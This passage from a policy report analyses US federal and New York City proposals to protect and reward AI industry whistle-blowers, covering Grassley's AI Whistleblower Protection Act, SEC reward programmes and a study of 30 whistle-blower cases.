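Under the bill, a whistleblower could report to a manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". She would not have to wait for a committee to open an inquiry, or go to a regulator first and wait 90 days, as in Australia. The bill also protects people who testify in a congressional investigation or assist it. It does not mention congressional aides, who usually receive the first email, though a court would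 probably treat telling a member's aide as telling the member. It does not protect disclosures to the press, state legislatures or city councils, so it would not cover testimony like that given to the New York City Council in October 2026.

The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it may not cover some disclosures of trade secrets. The federal immunity for revealing a trade secret to an official applies only when the person is reporting a suspected violation of the law. If an engineer gave a senator confidential test results to show a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the bill did not protect her. A court might well reject this argument because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every disclosure the bill protects.

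### Complaints, lawsuits and remedies

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure that Congress created for airline workers in 2000. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The aviation law does not give workers this option, and John Barnett, the Boeing whistle-blower, waited nearly four years for the department to finish its investigation.

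Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) states that the bill would give workers six years to file a claim. This may be misleading, because the six years apply to the lawsuit, which a worker can bring only after complaining to the Department of Labor. The bill adopts the rules of the aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days for that complaint, and does not set a longer deadline. A worker who took four months to find a lawyer might therefore be too late to bring a case.

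If the whistle-blower wins, the employer must give her back her job with the same seniority, pay her twice her lost pay with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including lawyers' fees. The doubling may be worth less than it seems at an AI company. According to figures that Ganz and Koch cite, about half of an Anthropic engineer's pay is equity. If a court counted only salary as back pay, the doubled amount would roughly equal the total pay she lost.

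Under the Act, no contract could waive a whistleblower's rights, and no agreement could force her into arbitration before she sought a remedy. Bullock and Arnold think this would settle whether a company can enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who makes a protected report. The Act would have done little for Sarah Wynn-Williams, because Meta started the arbitration against her and most of what she told the Senate was not about AI.

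### The dismissed executive and the burden of proof

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised child safety concerns. The company says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues take the case as evidence that AI staff cannot speak freely, but the known facts also fit OpenAI's account. In court, the outcome of such a case could depend on which side had the burden of proof.

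In many American retaliation claims, a worker must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. She has to disprove the company's explanation, although the company holds most of the emails and personnel records. The bill would instead apply the two-step rule from the aviation law.

OpenAI dismissed the executive within a few weeks of her report, and that timing would be useful evidence that the report contributed to the decision. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a Sarbanes-Oxley case against the bank UBS, that a worker under this rule need not prove that her employer meant to retaliate. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

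The company could do this with records of when the male employee complained, who investigated, and how it had treated other managers accused of the same thing. OpenAI should win if he complained before she raised her concerns and it had dismissed others for similar conduct. If the accusation appeared only after she objected to the launch, the standard would be much harder to meet.

She might not reach that stage under present law. California uses the same two-step rule, but section 1102.5 of its Labor Code requires her to suspect a breach of the law, and the special protection in SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks. A product that harms children one at a time may not break the law or count as a catastrophic risk. Under the bill she could argue that the product was a substantial and specific danger, though OpenAI could reply that it had responded to her concerns appropriately.

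### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, welcome the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistle-blower law contains. They argue that this wording would require a worker to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and would let a company cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

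This overstates the burden, because a whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Some staff would have good grounds for that belief. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times reported that month that OpenAI executives had rejected employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. But an engineer who discovers a danger may never learn what senior managers did about it, and the clause could discourage her from reporting until she does. Removing it would do companies little harm, since she would still need evidence of a substantial and specific danger.

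The table lists other changes that Gitau and colleagues propose.

| Subject | The bill now | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Protects reports of breaches of federal law only | Add breaches of state laws on AI, and reports to state regulators |
| Equity | Does not mention it | Include equity in double back pay |
| Timing | Worker must show that her report contributed | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report |
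| Visas | Does not mention them | Let a worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable during her case |
| Contracts | Workers cannot waive their rights | Also forbid agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does |
| Penalties | None beyond what the worker receives | Up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and possible prison terms for managers |
| Public disclosure | Does not protect it | Protect it if official channels have failed or would be futile, or the danger is imminent |

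The change on state laws closes a gap in the bill. SB 53 sets safety duties that federal law does not. Without the change, a worker who told Congress that her company was breaching those duties could rely on the bill only if she could also describe a danger or a security lapse.

The change on equity would probably matter most to senior staff. A California court recently held, in Shah v. Skillz, that stock options are not wages, so workers cannot be sure that "back pay" would include them. The proposed 90-day presumption would add less, because a dismissal soon after a report is already good evidence under the two-step rule.

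The visa proposal addresses a real fear, since foreign staff who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues describe the POWER Act as a direct precedent for it, but that was also only a bill. The public disclosure proposal resembles the rules in the EU's Whistleblower Directive. It also goes further than the guide by Ganz and Koch, who worked on both documents but advised in the guide against protecting public disclosure in the United States.

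Gitau and colleagues also ask for early court orders to keep a worker in her job while her case continues. Similarly, under the existing aviation procedure, if the Labor Department finds reasonable cause to believe she suffered retaliation, it can order the employer to take her back at once, even if the employer objects. But investigations often take far longer than the 60 days the law allows, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such orders.

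### The contracted tester under the bill

The bill would protect a self-employed tester whom the AI company pays directly, because it covers independent contractors. Releasing a model despite a dangerous test result could count as a failure to respond appropriately, even if the release was lawful. The tester could write to the chair of a congressional committee before any hearing, which Californian law does not clearly protect. The company could not rely on a contract that waived this right, and it could not blacklist the tester afterwards. If the company ended the contract early, the tester could claim compensation.

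A tester employed by a testing firm would be much less secure. The bill would stop the firm from punishing its employee, but it would not restrain the AI company, which pays the firm rather than the tester. The company could end the firm's access to its models or sue the tester over a non-disclosure agreement between them. Gitau and colleagues add that evaluators often work under unpaid partnerships, so the AI company may not be paying anyone. They propose covering any person who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and extending the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence that person's work through a contract.

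To support this, they cite Lawson v. FMR (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. The precedent supports only part of the proposal, because the workers in that case sued their own employer, a private contractor, whereas the tester needs protection from the client. The federal law on government contractors has the same limit.

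The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is also a particular problem for outside testers, who may know the test result and the release date but not whether the company added safeguards in between. Asking the company before reporting might reveal the tester as the whistle-blower. The bill would not help a tester who reported to a committee of a state legislature or city council.

### Objections to the bill

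By mid-2025 the AI industry had not seriously opposed the bill, according to Bullock and Arnold. They think it would burden companies very little, because it only bars them from punishing whistleblowers and does not require them to file reports or follow particular safety practices.

One objection is that "danger" is too vague a word for a law that can cost a company large sums. The full phrase, "substantial and specific danger", comes from the law on federal employees, and judges have interpreted it for decades. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 an appeals court accepted that Teresa Chambers, the former chief of the US Park Police, had disclosed such a danger. She had told a newspaper that accidents had increased on a road near Washington that had half the recommended number of officers.

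Her warning described a particular road and a particular shortage. A report that a named model helped testers plan a cyberattack is similarly specific, but Jacob Coxon's warning that AI might soon kill everyone probably is not. Judges have less experience with unlikely but enormous dangers, so it would remain unclear how the phrase applies to some of the risks that most worry AI staff.

The bill's definition of a security vulnerability is looser. Almost any software has some lapse that "could potentially" help a thief, and the bill does not require the lapse to be serious. A company might therefore face claims from staff who had reported trivial flaws. It could still dismiss them for other reasons, though it would need good evidence of those reasons.

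Companies also worry that a broad law would let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects reports only inside the company or to the government, and not to the media or watchdog groups. This answers the fear about competitors, but a worker could still give secrets to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill does not require the worker to do so in confidence. A member who revealed a secret in a speech to the House or Senate would be immune from a lawsuit. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring workers to mark technical details as confidential, or by naming a few committees to receive them. The bill would probably also make theft harder, because staff could safely report the weaknesses that thieves would use.

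Whistle-blowers' rights depend on the state where they work, which weakens the possible objection that the bill duplicates state law. New York protects employees and contractors who report dangers that break no law, but California's two statutes cover few such reports. The bill would not need a new agency, because the Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes.

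A special law for one industry is harder to justify. Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistle-blower laws work best when they target how a particular industry silences its staff. Congress wrote the financial laws after the energy company Enron collapsed and after the crisis of 2008, and Sayidali and colleagues think it should not wait for a similar disaster in AI. Railway workers already have a statute that covers reports of hazardous conditions.

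This explains why an AI company's contracts and shares need special rules, but the bill contains few such rules. Its main advance, protection for reporting dangers that break no law, would be just as useful in a chemical plant. The bill also applies to every employer that uses AI, so it would protect a nurse who reported a hospital's dangerous AI system but might not protect a colleague who reported an equally dangerous older machine. A general law like New York's would avoid this distinction, but it would affect every industry and probably attract far more opposition. The narrower bill is easier to defend because Congress might pass it.

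### How the bill stalled

Grassley introduced the bill with fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Two California representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the House version.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which deals with employment law. Senator Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. In June 2025, his office publicised a letter supporting the bill that 22 groups had sent to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the labour committee. The groups complained that the companies' agreements discouraged staff from disclosing information to the federal government, "including Congress".

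A year later Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. At the start of December 2026 congressional leaders were still negotiating the final text, and the best-known AI proposals for it concerned chip exports to China. It was not clear whether the leaders would include the whistle-blower amendment.

In late September 2026, during the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation, Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure avoids a committee vote and a long debate, but any single senator can stop it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* explains in a report on another measure. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. No published account appears to name the senator who objected or give the reason. Republican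 senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, Lau and colleagues report, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

The House was also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### The FRONTIER Act and state law

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft of a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which contained its own protections for whistle-blowers. The 269-page draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. That bill would require large developers to publish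 information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Obernolte's office said that a uniform national standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

The two bills could strengthen each other. The FRONTIER Act would make some dangerous practices violations of federal law, and Grassley's bill would protect people who reported them to Congress. Whistle-blowers would then less often have to argue about what counts as a substantial danger.

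But overriding state law could remove protections workers already have. If the FRONTIER Act replaced SB 53, safety staff in California might lose their right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, but staff could no longer use it to report breaches of SB 53's duties. If Congress overrode state AI laws without passing the whistle-blower bill, some workers would be worse off. In December 2025 a coalition of whistle-blower groups sent a letter supporting Grassley's bill and opposing the overriding of state law.

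### Prospects in the new Congress

Unless the bill becomes law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Grassley or a colleague would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Grassley will lose his chairmanship, but the new chair of the labour committee may be more willing to hold a vote. Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior member on the Democratic side, would be in line for the post and has proposed a far stricter law that would ban superintelligence.

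The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and so at least four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. Republicans Grassley and Hawley have already sponsored it. President Trump's position is harder to predict. In September 2026 he preferred a voluntary agreement with the companies to binding rules. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. However, he has less reason to veto a bill that only forbids retaliation than one that restricts AI development.

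Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the Democrats to push for AI safety laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, won a seat in the House and has called for federal protection for AI whistle-blowers. The final amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its protections, and the same could happen to a federal law.

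Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. This would make stronger protections such as New York's more likely to survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. That could complicate the whistle-blower bill too, because he is one of its two original House sponsors and a leading supporter of overriding state AI laws.

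In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to ask their contacts in industry and government what went wrong and tell Congress. Because a caucus is informal and cannot summon witnesses, a worker who spoke to it might not be assisting an official inquiry. Grassley's bill would still protect the worker, because it covers reports to any individual member of Congress.

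## Proposals for paid rewards and a whistle-blower office for AI

Grassley's bill would compensate workers whose employers had punished them, but would not pay for the information itself. Some researchers and the speaker of the New York City Council want to offer whistle-blowers a share of the money authorities recover from AI companies. The best-known programme of this kind is the SEC's, under the Dodd-Frank Act.

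### How the SEC pays for information

The SEC rewards people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, but that person does not have to be an employee. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the whistle-blowers in a case together receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. A whistle-blower can submit a tip anonymously through a lawyer, but must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her.

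Suppose an engineer tells the SEC that her publicly traded company told investors about a safety test it never ran. If the SEC fines the company $20 million and collects $15 million, she would receive between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. Because her maximum award is below $5 million, the SEC would normally give her the full 30%, unless she had delayed unreasonably, taken part in the deception or provided little help. The full $4.5 million is about eight years' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. If a colleague had also supplied important evidence, the two would share that amount.

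Whistle-blowers would get nothing if the company never paid. In September 2025 the SEC recognised a whistle-blower who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid no award because it had not collected any money.

In the 2025 financial year, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and rejected claims from 275. A year earlier it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), though one very large award can distort a year's total. In the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

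Advocates warn that such denials will discourage people from coming forward, but the number of tips had not fallen by September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received that year, and more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 it received in 2024. Everyone else sent about 15,000 tips in 2025, up from fewer than 11,000 the year before.

### Thirty whistle-blowers from other industries

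Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a similar programme for AI. A single office would receive and investigate tips from the whole industry and reward the people who sent them. To find out what whistle-blowers need, they studied 30 of them, including John Barnett of Boeing, in 15 industries and in cases dating from 1978 to 2020.

They drew the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistle-blowers. For each case they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and how the person reported it. They marked any point the sources did not settle as unknown, so some results are ranges.

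| Finding | Cases out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 26 |
| Grudge | At least 10 |
| Financial motive | 8 |
| Made the first report inside the organisation | 15 |
| Made the last report to an outsider | At least 25 |
| Sought anonymity | 4 |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 to 20 |
| Lost the job unfairly | 6 to 9 |
| Received death threats | 4 to 7 |
| Suffered lasting harm to their career | 13 to 17 |

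Many of these people had more than one motive. At least 13 feared retaliation before they spoke, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report. AI staff have also expressed doubt that the government would act on reports.

Everyone in the sample spoke up and became well known for it. The study therefore cannot show how they differed from colleagues who kept quiet, the people a reward would have to persuade. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and accept that their method probably undercounts anonymous whistle-blowers, who rarely become famous. The method may also overstate retaliation, since a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy. Even without these biases, a sample of 30 is so small that the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

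Judging motives is also difficult, because whistle-blowers have a reason to present themselves as selfless. Beri and Baker compared whistle-blowers' statements with other people's accounts and published the evidence for each judgement. They also cite a study of 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies under a law that gives successful claimants 15% to 25% of the money recovered. The participants most often named integrity, justice and altruism as their motives, and half reported health problems caused by stress.

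The study ends with ten recommendations for an AI whistle-blower office and the laws behind it:

1. Pay whistle-blowers a large percentage of the sanction.
2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
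6. Protect whistle-blowers' identities against hackers.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust in the office, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

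The advice service resembles the agency that Margaret Mitchell suggested to the Senate in 2024. The EU's AI Office already accepts anonymous tips online but does not pay for them.

The 30 cases support the recommendations on protection better than the one on payment. Only four of the whistle-blowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of how a reward would change behaviour. Beri and Baker rely instead on economic models, a review of experiments that found people more willing to report wrongdoing for money, and the SEC's record. They would pay AI whistle-blowers a larger share of the sanction than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the sanction was very large, because AI staff risk unusually well-paid careers. But the reward must stay below the sanction, or a company and a whistle-blower could arrange a violation and split the profit.

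Baker, Kulp and colleagues had earlier compared whistle-blower programmes with technical methods, such as monitoring devices attached to AI chips, as ways for countries to check that others are obeying an international agreement on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they conclude that whistle-blower programmes are simpler and could start sooner, but that the programmes' effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

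### Where the 40% figure comes from

The fraud figures in Ganz and Koch's guide, 40% for whistle-blowers and 16.5% for internal audits, appear to come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Its 2016 survey of fraud investigators attributed 39.1% of cases to tips and 16.5% to internal audits.

Ganz and Koch credit the whole 40% to whistle-blowers, but only about half of the tips in the survey came from employees. The others came from customers, suppliers, competitors and anonymous sources, so employees probably exposed closer to a fifth of the cases. The survey also covered only detected fraud, so it could not measure the share of all fraud that tips uncover.

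The figures are an even poorer guide to AI safety, because in most of the surveyed cases the employer was the victim. A company losing money to a dishonest employee has good reason to act on a tip, but a company that releases a model despite a dangerous test result may profit while other people bear the risk. The survey does support the more modest claim that people close to a problem often notice it before auditors do.

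### New York City's bills

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, announced a package of AI bills on 25 September 2026, as Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. The council examined the ten bills at its October hearing. Menin said that whistle-blowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard", according to Chen.

One bill would let any member of the public complain to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection about a breach of its AI rules. If the city recovered money, the person who complained could receive 25% of it, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* called the whistle-blower programme the first of its kind in the country. However, the city has for years paid residents who report idling lorries a share of the fines.

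The rewards could be small. The lead bill would bar companies from selling or deploying certain AI models in the city unless the models have had an outside assessment and a person can shut them down. The penalty would be up to $25,000 per violation, of which the complainant would receive at most $6,250. For an award to match the SEC's 2025 average of about $1.25 million, the city would have to prove about 200 violations in one case.

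Another bill would protect employees and certain contractors who report AI-related conduct that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific" threat to public health or safety. New York's state law already protects private workers who report such dangers. The city bill would also require reports to the mayor and the council on AI whistle-blowers' complaints, so council members could learn about problems even if no whistle-blower testified.

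A separate bill that council member Julie Won introduced in May would create something closer to a whistle-blower office. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), this office of AI oversight would receive and review complaints that a use of AI had broken consumer protection law.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed the payments but supported protection for employees and contractors who report genuine safety concerns in good faith. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued for the Chamber that the payments could encourage speculative lawsuits and raise costs without necessarily improving safety. He also objected that some of the bills would make companies meet standards that the city had not yet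 written. Until the city wrote them, whistle-blowers could not tell whether a company had broken them.

### Rewards depend on fines

A reward programme pays whistle-blowers a share of the penalty for breaking a law. A worker who reports a dangerous but lawful release, the kind of case the federal bill is meant to cover, therefore receives nothing. A legislature could pay for such reports from public funds, but officials would have no fine to help them judge what the information was worth.

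Even where AI laws set penalties, the amounts may be too low to fund attractive rewards. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for a violation. A single penalty of that size would not qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. Without that threshold, a 30% reward would be $300,000, about half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Beri and Baker want sanctions that outweigh the gains from breaking the law, but legislators would have to raise the penalties before a percentage-based reward could tempt many AI staff.

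The EU's fines are large enough to fund rewards for whistle-blowers. A company with €10 billion in revenue that makes a general-purpose model could be fined €300 million, or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and a 10% share for the whistle-blower would be €30 million. But the Whistleblower Directive does not require member states to offer rewards.

Rewards are also paid only after the investigation is finished and the penalty has been collected, so they cannot replace early court orders that maintain a dismissed worker's income while her case continues.

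### Weak claims and internal reporting

Paid rewards may attract false or trivial tips. Two people sent nearly half of the SEC's tips in 2025. The agency can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year.

Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to fines. If they often did, companies would expect fines whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. An office that filters tips well avoids this, but filtering takes staff, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people for the work. An AI office would receive fewer tips, but it would need people who can interpret a model's test results, and AI companies pay such people far more than a government can.

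A reward might also lead workers to bypass their own company, which could often fix a problem faster than a regulator. The SEC does not require internal reporting, but it can increase an award for someone who tried it. If a worker reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report, which reduces the fear that a colleague will claim the reward first. Half of the whistle-blowers in the 30 cases started inside their organisations, but few of them could have expected a reward, so their choices do not show whether a reward would lead workers to skip internal reporting.

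Rewards that grow with the fine create another bad incentive. Greater harm usually brings a larger fine, so a worker could gain by waiting to report it. The SEC can cut awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. The incentive is more worrying for AI, because the most valuable report is one that arrives before a dangerous release.

Some critics fear that payment weakens people's moral reasons for speaking up. Beri and Baker report that experiments have produced conflicting results, but they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, which found that rewards encourage whistle-blowing. Rewards may matter most to workers who share Daniel Kokotajlo's concerns but cannot afford to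 risk most of their family's wealth, as he was prepared to do.

### Rewards and evidence to a legislature

The SEC pays only for information that people submit to the SEC, so testimony to a committee earns no reward by itself. The SEC also rejects a claim as involuntary if the person submitted the information only after the SEC or certain other bodies, including Congress, had asked her about the subject. A friendly subpoena, which protects a witness from her former employer, could therefore disqualify her if it came before her tip, so she would be wise to write to the SEC first. At the hearing, the company could use the possible reward to question her motives, although the reward would have no bearing on whether her documents are authentic.

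The contracted tester could claim an SEC reward without being an employee, but only if the company had also misled investors or broken another securities law. An AI reward programme might be less generous to the tester. Beri and Baker suggest limiting rewards for people such as auditors, who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, and the same reasoning could apply to someone a company pays to test its models.

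In New York City, the tester could complain like any other member of the public, but would receive money only if the release broke a city rule. If the lead bill became law, releasing the model there without an outside assessment would be a violation. A company that obtained the assessment and released the model anyway might still be complying. In that case, the tester would have to rely on the bill that protects certain contractors. That bill would not pay the tester, but its protection would not depend on a law being broken.
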